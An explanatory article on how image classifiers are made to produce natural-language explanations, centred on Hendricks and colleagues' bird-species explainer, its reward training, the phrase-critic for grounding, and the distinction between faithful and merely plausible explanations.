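# Natural-language explanations for image classifiers, from bird species to radiology reports

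## What is a textual explanation of an image classification?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the name of a bird species or of a disease visible on a chest X-ray. A textual explanation is a sentence or short passage that gives reasons for that label. Long before computers could classify photographs well, rule-based programs for medical diagnosis could explain their advice by listing the rules behind it, which experts had written. A modern classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it has no such rules to list. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to write reasons for the labels given to photographs of North American birds, and believed it was the first deep-learning system of its kind.

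Researchers have since applied the idea to everyday scenes, self-driving cars and X-rays. In all of these areas, readers can judge an explanation by whether it describes the image correctly, whether it reports what the classifier based its decision on, and whether it is convincing. An explanation may meet some of these criteria but not others.

### How a picture becomes a label, and then a sentence

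A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters over the grid, then slide further filters over the results, through many layers. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while filters in later layers respond to larger patterns such as a beak. Before assigning a label, the network reduces the image to a list of numbers called a feature vector. The bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used has a feature vector of 8,192 numbers, none of which has to correspond to anything a bird watcher could name.

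The last layer turns this list into scores. For each class it multiplies every number in the feature vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum, give or take a constant, is the class's logit: its raw score. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

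Suppose the list held only two species, western grebe and Laysan albatross, with logits of 6 and 4. The grebe gets a probability of about 88% and the albatross about 12%, so the program outputs "western grebe" without giving a reason.

A language model, a network that has learned from example sentences which words tend to follow which, generates the reason. For this task, it also receives the feature vector. It starts from a marker for the beginning of a sentence and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It then picks one word, adds it to its input and repeats the process until it picks the marker for the end. The 2016 system did this with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a network design for sequences), while current systems mostly do it with transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

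The word "eye" can become likely after "this bird has a red" because the photograph shows a red eye or because "red" and "eye" often appeared together in the training sentences. A reader cannot tell from the finished sentence how much the photograph contributed.

### Description, definition and explanation

A sentence can describe an image accurately without explaining its label. Hendricks and colleagues illustrate this with two large birds, the western grebe and the Laysan albatross. An ordinary captioning system might describe a photograph of a western grebe as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water". This fits the image, but it could also fit a Laysan albatross, so it gives no reason to prefer one label to the other.

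A definition fits the class but may not fit the image. The system writes it from the label alone, so every western grebe gets the same text. If the bird is asleep with its head tucked into its back, the definition may still mention an eye and a beak that the photograph does not show.

An explanation has to fit both the image and the class. The paper's example describes the grebe as having "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". The red eye best distinguishes it from a Laysan albatross, which does not have one.

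Which features explain a classification depends on the alternatives. Western and Clark's grebes both have red eyes, and they look so alike that until the 1980s ornithologists took Clark's grebe for a pale form of the same species. So "red eye" doesn't explain why an image was classified as a western grebe rather than a Clark's grebe. A useful explanation would have to mention something like the black cap, which usually extends below the eye on a western grebe.

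*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) sets much the same two requirements for explanations from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and relate them or write text about them. It calls the requirements visual fidelity, meaning fit to the image, and contrastiveness, meaning the power to rule out other answers. In one example that does badly on both, a model asked for the time of day in a photograph answered noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that put the sun at its peak. The shadow detail was wrong, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock. A second program, which estimates how strongly a text supports a conclusion, gave the explanation 0.98 for noon but also 0.72 for afternoon, the correct answer.

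### Justification and introspection

The question "Why is this a western grebe?" can be about the bird or about the classifier. A justification gives visible evidence that the label fits the bird, and whether it is correct depends on that evidence, regardless of what the classifier computed. An introspection explains how the classifier arrived at the label. Hendricks and colleagues give "because it has red eyes" as an example of a justification and "because filter 2 has a high activation" as an example of an introspection. They chose to write justifications because filter numbers mean little to people who do not know how vision systems work.

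That choice is sensible for a bird guide but less suitable for finding faults. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), people who correct errors, predict the behaviour of critical systems or hold someone accountable need to know which kind of explanation they have. A rationalisation after the fact may match the system's behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. The paper also concedes that, for all but the most trivial problems, a full record of the computation would be neither understandable nor efficient enough to use. Any introspection that a person can read is therefore a summary that can be wrong.

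*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) aimed to produce introspective explanations of a network that controls a car. However, the example sentences in its training data came from people who had watched the driving, not from the drivers, and the paper acknowledges that these human explanations are often rationalisations themselves.

### Correctness, faithfulness, plausibility and persuasiveness

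Correctness is the extent to which an explanation's statements are true of the image and the subject. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three expert radiologists rate the correctness of chest X-ray explanations from 1 to 7, separately from whether the label was right. Both scores were necessary because a system can give bad reasons for a right label, or make accurate observations about an image and still label it wrongly.

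*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg, is the standard reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people who rate it. The paper is about language processing, but it discusses a case similar to the bird system, where a separate generator trained on human-written explanations produces text about a model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such training favours plausible text and does not guarantee faithfulness. Human raters cannot guarantee it either, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

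Persuasiveness is how much an explanation changes people's agreement with the label, whether or not the label is correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that other authors do the same. It is useful to distinguish the two because a person can rate an explanation highly and still reject the label, or find the explanation unconvincing and still accept the label. Accepting a system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

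An explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a western grebe on a lake. An experimenter covers parts of the picture one at a time and finds that the grebe logit drops sharply when the eye is covered and hardly changes otherwise. Here are four invented explanations of the label.

| "This is a western grebe because…" | True of the photograph? | Faithful? | Convincing? |
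|---|---|---|---|
| "…it has a long, pointed yellow beak." | yes | no | yes |
| "…there is a small red patch left of centre." | yes | yes | no |
| "…its lobed toes show under the water." | no | no | yes |
| "…it has a red eye, and a Laysan albatross has a dark one." | yes | yes | yes |

The beak is visible in the photograph, but the classifier did not use it. The red patch is the eye, which is what moved the score, but a bird watcher could object that a fishing float is red too. The sentence about toes sounds like an expert's because grebes have lobed toes and albatrosses do not. However, the feet are out of sight in this photograph, and a reader without the picture cannot know that. The sentence about the eye refers to the same few pixels as the one about the red patch, but in words a bird watcher can use.

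If the experimenter instead finds that the classifier responds to the dark, rippled water around the bird and ignores the eye, the same sentence about the red eye is unfaithful. Someone with the photograph and some knowledge of birds can check whether the sentence is correct, but checking whether it is faithful requires experiments on the classifier.

Showing that an explanation is useful does not replace those experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlights look better when the answer is right, even though they have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the computation leaves something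 out. How to measure that degree is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or models.

### Saliency maps and word-overlap scores

A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that estimates how much each region contributed to the output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed one by taking the derivative of the chosen class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the pixel's value would alter the logit. A single backward pass through the network computes this derivative for all pixels.

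Many medical studies, that of Kayser and colleagues among them, use a later method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) named Grad-CAM. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ still has a map $A^k$ of where in the image it responded. The method takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every position in that map and averages these derivatives into one weight, $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the maps with their weights and sets negative values to zero:

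$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks in the paper, and software enlarges it to cover the photograph. For the grebe, it might show a warm-coloured patch over the head. This gives a location, but it cannot show whether the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or the edge of the cap made the difference. A sentence can name the feature, but it is usually less directly connected to the network's computation. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) therefore classifies saliency maps as introspection and text generators as post-hoc rationalisation. However, a heatmap is not faithful just because it is closer to the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and want that claim tested.

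Word-overlap scores measure how closely a generated text matches reference texts that people wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of the generated wording also occurs in the references. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words and can count synonyms as matches. CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) compares phrases of one to four words and gives rare phrases more weight. The weight includes the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in the references for every image therefore gets zero weight, and "red eye" gets more weight than "this bird has".

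These scores are calculated from text alone, without the image or the classifier. If the reference has "a red eye" and the system writes "a black eye", most of the words still match, but the sentence is wrong about the feature that distinguishes the grebe from the albatross. A high score does not establish plausibility either. Vedantam and colleagues observe that the sentence people like best is often not the one most similar to what people write.

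### Explaining a finished classifier, or training one to explain

Some systems explain the labels of an already trained classifier without changing it, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. Others, called self-explaining models, learn to predict and explain together. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) argue that the predicted reasons play no part in the classification in the joint image classifiers they discuss, even though one network produces both the label and the reason. They add that the changed training often lowers accuracy. Their own method is post-hoc and builds its sentences from the classifier's most influential filters.

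Vision-language models make the distinction less clear, because the same model can give its answer and then a reason, or write out its reasoning first and base the answer on it. For these models too, fluency is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) reports substantial gaps between the explanations these models give and the causes of their answers.

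The X-ray system of Kayser and colleagues belongs to the self-explaining group. It predicts a label from the image, then writes a sentence based on both, having learned to do this from sentences in radiology reports. In a radiology report, a radiologist records findings, which are observations from the image such as an opacity (a pale area) or an effusion (a collection of fluid), and then an impression. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the impression should give a specific diagnosis when possible. The report resembles a textual explanation because its findings can support the diagnosis as the red eye supports "western grebe".

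## How did Hendricks and colleagues make a bird classifier give reasons?

Hendricks and colleagues attached a sentence generator to an existing bird classifier. The classifier predicts the species. The generator receives that prediction along with the classifier's feature vector for the photograph, and completes a sentence such as "This is a western grebe because". A third network, used only in training, predicts the species from the generated words alone, and the generator gets a reward for sentences that make this easy. The reward is the paper's main invention, but it can also lead the generator to mention features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

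### The photographs and the descriptions

Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, assembled 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 60 for each species. Researchers usually call the collection CUB. It is a hard test for a classifier, since some species, many sparrows among them, look almost the same even to expert bird watchers. The best program that Wah and colleagues tried on full, uncropped photographs named the right species 10.3% of the time. The classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used five years later managed 84%. (That figure may be a little generous. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, a large collection on which researchers often pretrain their networks.)

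Reed, Akata and colleagues collected the sentences for a different project, *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), which used text to help a network recognise species it had never seen in training. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to describe each bird's appearance in at least ten words, and gave them a diagram of bird parts. They did not tell the workers the species, and asked them not to name it even if they knew it. They also asked them to leave out the background and whatever the bird was doing. Reed and colleagues report ten sentences per photograph, while Hendricks and colleagues report five.

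None of these sentences is an explanation, because nobody asked the workers what set a bird apart from similar species. Some workers mentioned it anyway. One description of a red-winged blackbird includes "a small red and yellow portion in its wing", which is what a bird watcher would look for. Other workers left out such features, and some who described the bronzed cowbird didn't mention its striking red eyes.

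Because of the ban on describing backgrounds, a generator trained on these sentences has almost no examples that mention water or branches. It is therefore very unlikely to mention them, even if the classifier relies on them. The generator also doesn't learn the word "because" from the data. The program prints the species name and "because", then adds a generated fragment in the same form as the descriptions.

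### From photograph and label to words

The classifier is a modified version of VGG, a widely used convolutional network. It replaces VGG's last layers with a feature vector that records how strongly pairs of filters respond together. Storing the full list of pairs takes a lot of memory, so the classifier approximates it with a vector of 8,192 numbers, which it passes to the generator.

Hendricks and colleagues adapted their generator from an image-captioning design that several of them had published in 2015. It has two stacked LSTMs. Each LSTM has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each word to carry information about the sentence so far. The first LSTM takes in the previous word. The second takes in the first's output, the feature vector and the predicted label. It then computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program draws the next word at random using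 these probabilities.

Hendricks and colleagues added the predicted label as an input and tried several ways of representing each species as numbers. The method that worked best was to train a captioning LSTM first, then average its hidden states over the training sentences for each species. The label therefore summarizes how people describe that species. "Painted bunting" makes certain colour words more likely even before the photograph has any influence.

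Adding the label can help when the image features are ambiguous, such as when a small red mark could be an eye or an eyebrow and the species indicates which. But then "red eye" in the finished sentence is partly inferred from the label that the sentence is supposed to support.

### Imitating the descriptions

The generator learns from two training signals. The first, which the paper calls the relevance loss, measures how improbable the generator finds the words that people wrote:

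$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t}, I, C)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C$ the species, $w_t$ word number $t$ of the human-written sentence, $w_{<t}$ the words before it, $T$ the length of the sentence and $N$ the number of examples in a training batch. If the generator gives the next word of the human-written sentence a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the sum, compared with about 3.0 at a probability of 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum smaller.

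The formula is missing its minus sign in the preprint, the conference paper and Hendricks's doctoral thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language* (2019). This must be a slip. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so minimising the printed formula would teach the generator to avoid the words that people used. The thesis also calls the formula the standard cross-entropy loss, which has the minus sign.

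A generator trained with only this loss is an ordinary captioning system that also takes the species as an input. The loss gives "red" in "red eye" no more weight than "pointy" in "pointy beak", so phrases that fit many birds will score quite well.

### Rewarding sentences that give the species away

The second signal favours words that distinguish the species. Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM to read a human-written description, without the photograph, and assign it to one of the 200 species. They then froze this sentence classifier and used it to mark the generator's work. If $\tilde w$ is a sentence drawn from the generator, its reward is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species:

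$$R_D(\tilde w) = p(C\mid \tilde w)$$

Training minimises the relevance loss minus the expected reward, where $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts:

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big]$$

The reward applies to a whole sentence because a single word is often not enough to identify a species. Many birds are black, and several have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

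This loss is harder to train with than the first one. Backpropagation, the usual method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. If a tiny change raises the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31, the program will either draw the same word as before or switch to a different one. The reward depends on the words drawn, so it also either stays the same or jumps, and it has no useful derivative with respect to the weights. Summing the reward over every possible sentence is infeasible, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{45}$ sentences of fifteen words.

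The way round this is an algorithm called REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the fact that the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$:

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)] = \sum_{\tilde w} R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\, p(\tilde w) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

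The right-hand side needs no derivative of the reward. It needs only the derivative of the log-probability of a sentence, which is a smooth function of the weights and which backpropagation can supply. It is also an average, so a program can estimate it by drawing sentences. For a drawn sentence with reward $r$, which now counts as a fixed number, the gradient for training becomes

$$\nabla_W\big[L_R - \lambda\, r\,\log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

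Williams proved that such estimates are right on average, though any single one may be far off. The proof also covers tasks where the reward comes only after a series of steps, as it does here once the sentence is complete. Every word in a well-rewarded sentence then gets the same credit, including words that did nothing to raise the reward.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the generator can write only two sentences for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird. A single adjustable number $\theta$ controls their probabilities, and raising it makes the specific sentence more likely. We set $\lambda$ and the step size to 1 and ignore the relevance loss.

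| Sentence drawn | Probability | Reward | Slope of log-probability | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a black bird with a pointy beak" | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.2 | −0.004 |
| "a black bird with a red eye" | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | +0.32 |

The change in $\theta$ is the reward times the slope. Drawing the generic sentence makes it very slightly more likely, because its reward is small but positive. Drawing the specific sentence raises its probability from 20% to about 26% in one step. On average the change is 0.8 × (−0.004) + 0.2 × 0.32, or about +0.061, so over many draws the generator becomes more likely to mention the red eye.

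Williams's general rule also allows a baseline, which the program subtracts from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.096, the average reward in this example, the generic sentence has a below-average reward, so drawing it moves $\theta$ up by about 0.015 instead of slightly down. The average change remains 0.061, but the individual steps vary less. Hendricks and colleagues' formula has no baseline.

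The reward does not depend on the photograph. If this cowbird had its back to the camera, "a red eye" would still receive a reward of 0.40. Only the relevance loss encourages the generator to describe what is visible, and it does so indirectly, by training the generator to imitate descriptions written by people who were looking at the picture.

### How five versions compared

Hendricks and colleagues trained versions of the generator with and without the photograph, the label and the reward to see which mattered. They used METEOR and CIDEr to score the sentences against human descriptions of the same photograph. For class similarity, they computed CIDEr against the pooled descriptions of all photographs of the species. For class rank, they repeated that comparison for all 200 species and recorded the rank of the true one, so 1 would be perfect. The last column shows the average rank, from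 1 to 5, that experienced bird watchers gave each version's sentences as explanations. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Version | Input | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | label | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | photograph | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | both | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
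| Explanation-discriminative | photograph | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Explanation | both | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model ranks first in every column. The reward accounts for much of the improvement on CIDEr, adding 9.9 points to the version given only the photograph and 12 to the version given both inputs. These gains are less surprising because CIDEr puts more weight on rare phrases, which a sentence classifier also relies on.

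The bird watchers' verdict is much less clear. Two of them ranked the models' sentences for 91 photographs. Random ranking would give each model an average of about 3, so the full model's winning average of 2.78 is a modest lead. The definition model, which does not use the photograph, is only 0.14 behind. Chance alone would typically produce a gap between two models of about 0.17 with two independent rankings of every photograph, and about 0.23 with one. This test therefore cannot establish that experts prefer the full model to a stock sentence about the species. The bird watchers also ranked the version with the reward but no label last, although it came second on METEOR and CIDEr.

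The preprint's text lists the description model as runner-up in this test, but the table shows it in fourth place. The conference version corrects the runner-up to the definition model.

The conference version also reports a test in which five Mechanical Turk workers read a sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to. A sentence passed if at least four of the five chose correctly. Sentences from the full model passed for 56% of 200 photographs, against 52% for the description model. Random guessing would pass about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence help. The difference between the models is eight photographs, which is weak evidence that the full model's sentences are better.

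### Does the sentence come from the bird or from the label?

The sentence classifier picked the right species for 59% of the full model's sentences but only 22% of human-written validation sentences, which is low but still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. It therefore identified the species much more reliably from generated text than from text by people who were looking at the bird.

This is partly because the workers were not trying to identify anything, whereas the generator had trained against this very classifier. For that reason, Hendricks and colleagues call the measure unfair and leave it out of their table. A sentence can be true and still be more distinctive than what a casual observer would write. But the generator had the species as an input, so recovering the species from its output is weak evidence that it used the image. A generator that wrote a unique code word for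 each species would score 100% without using the image at all, although the relevance loss discourages such output.

The thesis gives figures for all five versions, which make this worry more concrete. The scores are slightly lower here, with the full model at 54.4% and the definition model second at 38.1%. Two other versions see the photograph but lack either the label, which gives 34.1%, or the reward, which gives 28.7%. The description model scores 14.7%. Without the reward, then, adding the photograph to a model that already had the label made the species harder to recognise from the text. When Hendricks tried a different classifier that looks at regions of the image as well as the words, the five versions scored almost the same, between 63.6% and 65.6%.

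The conference version mentions in passing the comparison that most cleanly isolates what the photograph contributes. Hendricks and colleagues trained the definition model with the reward, so it had the label and the reward but not the photograph. It scored 28.6 on METEOR, 51.7 on CIDEr and 48.8 on class similarity, with a class rank of 15.5. The full model scored 0.6 points higher on METEOR and 5 points higher on CIDEr, which is roughly what the photograph adds to these scores once the label and the reward are in place. A system can therefore get most of the way to the paper's best results without the photograph.

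These are averages, and the photograph clearly affects the explanation in some cases. The definition model describes every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head. The full model mentioned the spot for a bird that had one, but described a black and white striped head for a bird without one.

In a more direct test, reported in the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues had the generator explain photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, each under all three labels. Given the label "painted bunting", it described the cliff swallow as "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". The swallow's belly is not red, and under the correct label the generator had given it a white breast. Given the same "painted bunting" label, it described the oriole, an orange bird with a black head, as "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat".

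Hendricks and colleagues conclude that the painted bunting label encourages certain colour words. They also see a sign that the oriole photograph had some influence, because red and yellow are close to the oriole's yellow-orange. This second point is doubtful, because the photograph of the actual painted bunting produced the same sentence, so the label alone can account for it. The swallow photograph is better evidence of some influence, since it produced a different sentence under the bunting label.

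Three photographs are only an illustration, and painted buntings are unusually colourful, but the test is well designed because it changes the label and keeps the picture the same. The conference version replaced it with real classifier mistakes. In one, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the generator described "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". According to the paper, explanations of wrong labels often mention features that the bird shares with the predicted species. That may be true, but classifiers tend to confuse birds that look alike, so a sentence can fit both the picture and the wrong label whichever of the two it came from. Forcing a label that the picture does not suggest is a much better way to separate the influence of the label from that of the picture.

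The generator probably uses both the image and the label, relying most on the label when people tend to describe the species in the same words. This usually does little harm when the label is right, since most painted buntings in field-guide plumage do match the usual description. But if the label is wrong, the sentence may support the error with features that aren't in the picture.

### Why the claim stops at justification

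The generator has no access to how the classifier reached its label. If someone replaced the classifier's last layer with one that weighs the 8,192 features quite differently but still outputs "bronzed cowbird" for a given photograph, the generator would receive the same feature vector and the same label. It would therefore produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, even though the reasons for the decision had changed. Neither training signal could have prevented this, because the first compares the sentence with human descriptions of birds and the second measures whether another network can predict the species from it.

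The strongest claim the method could support is therefore that it justifies the classifier's decisions, not that it introspects on them. Hendricks's thesis goes further and calls the output "rationalizations". The conference paper also suggests that explanations of visual systems could help people understand a network's mistakes and improve classifiers, but this system is poorly suited to that for the same reason. Hendricks and colleagues expected later models to look "deeper" into the network. *InterpNET* (2017) soon generated bird explanations from a classifier's internal activations and raised the METEOR score from 29.2 to 37.9, although a closer match to human descriptions does not prove that the explanations are faithful to the classifier.

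Even a justification has to be true of the bird, and Hendricks later measured how often the generated sentences were. Given each photograph and its correct species, the generator produced 100 sentences, and the program kept the most probable one. Mechanical Turk workers checked these sentences phrase by phrase and found 77% of the phrases in the pictures, but only 52% of the sentences had every phrase right. By then Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, had conceded that such generators may mention features that are typical of a species but missing from the image. They had added a "phrase-critic", a network that scores candidate sentences by how well their phrases match the picture.

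## How are phrases tied to what is visible in the image?

One remedy for sentences that mention absent features is to check each phrase against the photograph before showing the sentence to a reader. Linking a phrase to the image region it describes is called grounding. The phrase-critic of Hendricks and colleagues uses grounding to choose among sentences written by the 2016 bird generator. Other systems point to a region as part of the explanation. Both approaches make it easier to check whether an explanation is true of the image, but neither establishes what the classifier based its decision on.

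### From a sentence to boxes on a photograph

A rule-based program first cuts each of the generator's 100 candidate sentences into phrases that pair a noun with an adjective, such as "red beak" or "feathers are speckled".

A grounding model searches the image for what each phrase describes. It scores many rectangular boxes by how well they match the phrase and returns the one with the highest score. The bird dataset has no boxes around body parts. Hendricks and colleagues used an existing grounding model trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which people had boxed and labelled objects and regions.

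The grounding model returns a box whether or not the feature is there. In one of the paper's examples, the phrase "blue backpack" lands near a man's shoulder in a photograph with no backpack. No single cut-off score would separate the features that are present from those that are absent, because raw scores are not comparable between phrases or photographs. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct match for "yellow eye", because a belly has a less definite outline. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* that every explanation tends to score lower when something partly hides the bird.

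The phrase-critic is trained to turn the scores for individual phrases into a single score for the whole sentence. For each phrase, it receives the words, the visual features of the box and the raw score. An LSTM processes these inputs phrase by phrase, and a small network computes the sentence score from the result.

The program discards sentences that are too improbable under the generator (a log-probability below −5) and picks the highest-scoring one left. The filter is needed because a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice can score well if the bird has a long neck.

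### Turning a black beak red

To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed false sentences about each photograph. Descriptions of other photographs worked badly because many were too obviously wrong to teach the critic much, and others happened to be true of this bird too. So they took true descriptions and changed only a colour, a size or a body part, turning "black beak" into "red beak", for instance. This assumes that a beak cannot be both colours, which is usually safe, although people could fairly call a head with a red crown and black cheeks either red or black.

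Each photograph got ten false sentences, each paired with a true one. If $S_p$ is the critic's score for the true sentence and $S_n$ its score for the false one, the loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_n - S_p + 1)$$

Suppose the true sentence scores 1.4 and the false one 0.9. The gap is 0.5 short of the required margin of 1, so the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores apart. If the true sentence still scores 1.4, the loss is zero once the false one scores 0.4 or less. The loss depends only on the difference between the two sentences' scores for the same photograph, so a branch in front of the bird doesn't affect it if both scores drop equally.

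For a Brewer's blackbird, the 2017 abstract reports that the critic scored "a black bird with a white eye and long pointy black beak" at 1.46 and a sentence about a shiny all-blue bird with a yellow eye at −2.88.

### Does the critic choose truer sentences?

Mechanical Turk workers checked the critic's choices in the same test that found about half of the generator's own choices fully correct. The test used 2,000 photographs and counted a phrase as correct if at least two of three workers saw it in the picture.

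| How the program chose the sentence | Correct phrases | Fully correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable under the generator | 76.6% | 52.1% |
| Highest average grounding score | 76.3% | 49.9% |
| Phrase-critic | 78.0% | 62.0% |

Raw grounding scores did no better than ignoring the photograph at this stage, which supports the case for a critic. With the critic, fully correct sentences rose by ten points. (The paper's text gives 59.7%, 51.5% and 47.7% for the critic, the generator and the grounding scores, and does not explain the discrepancy. The gain is still eight points.)

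Oddly, the share of correct phrases rose by only 1.3 points. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that sentences gained more because the critic trains on whole sentences, but shorter sentences could produce the same pattern. If 77% of phrases are correct and errors are independent, about 59% of two-phrase sentences will be fully correct, compared with 46% of three-phrase ones. The workers judged only whether the phrases were true, so this test doesn't measure whether the chosen sentences still distinguish the species.

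The critic also makes mistakes. In an example from Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, a northern flicker with a black beak is holding a red fruit, and the sentence the critic chose describes a "red beak". A reader who sees the box can at least guess what went wrong. Workers found explanations with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases and equally informative in another 49.3%.

### Finding the wrong word in a caption

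Hendricks and colleagues also tried the critic on FOIL, a dataset of captions for everyday photographs in which some captions have a single wrong word. The three tasks are to decide whether a caption is wrong, find the wrong word, and replace it. They trained the critic for these tasks on FOIL's own correct and incorrect captions.

The program finds the error by removing one word at a time and picking the word whose removal raises the critic's score the most. It then tries replacement words and keeps the one that gives the highest score. In one example, a caption about a lady walking past a boat scores 0.25, and the same caption with "train" instead of "boat" scores 0.71.

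| Model | Detects the error | Finds the word | Corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioner | 42.2% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Question-answering model | 64.1% | 38.8% | 4.2% |
| Grounding model alone | 56.7% | 39.8% | 8.8% |
| Phrase-critic | 87.0% | 73.7% | 49.6% |

These gains are large, and much larger than those on birds. But some of FOIL's errors are easy to spot without the picture. One caption describes a girl in a helmet "riding a glove", which the critic scored 0.00. The comparison doesn't include a caption-only model, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from grounding.

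Errors created by swapping words are also tidier than the mistakes systems make themselves. *GAVEL* (2026) instead collects mismatches between images and text produced by current captioning and image-generating models. It pairs each image and caption with an explanation of any error and boxes showing where the error is.

### Naming what is missing

Sometimes the best reason for a label is a feature that the bird lacks. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses the phrase-critic to find features that are missing from the image, then writes sentences of the form "this is not an X because it does not have Y". Nobody had collected such sentences, and collecting them would have required one for every wrong species, so the method builds them from ordinary explanations.

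Take a photograph of a blue-winged warbler. The 2016 generator calls it "a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak", which would fit a common yellowthroat equally well. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the rival species by finding the most similar photograph, in terms of the classifier's features, that shows a different species. Here that is a common yellowthroat.
2. It collects noun phrases from generated explanations of yellowthroats, among them "black face".
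3. The critic scores these phrases against the warbler photograph, and the program keeps the phrase with the lowest score.
4. A rule negates the phrase, giving "This is not a Common Yellowthroat because it does not have a black face."

That sentence is helpful if the rival is a male yellowthroat, but females have no black mask, so a missing mask does not rule out the species. The method looks for features typical of the rival, which some individual birds may lack.

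To measure errors, Hendricks and colleagues counted how often the supposedly missing feature appeared in people's descriptions of the photograph. This happened for 16.3% of phrases picked at random from the candidates, 9.0% of those picked by a simpler classifier trained on the bird data to judge whether a phrase fits an image, and 7.4% of those picked by the critic. The true error rates are probably higher, because people describe only some of what they see and any visible feature they left out was counted as missing.

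Hendricks and colleagues did not test whether the classifier would have changed its answer if the feature had been there, though the word "counterfactual" can suggest that it would. They note that one could change the colour of a wing and watch the output, but that such edits are hard to make in natural photographs. They also say that their text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning.

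### Learning to write and point together

The phrase-critic adds boxes to existing sentences. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) instead built a model that points to parts of the image before writing an explanation. They also collected sentences that people had written as explanations, which the bird work had lacked.

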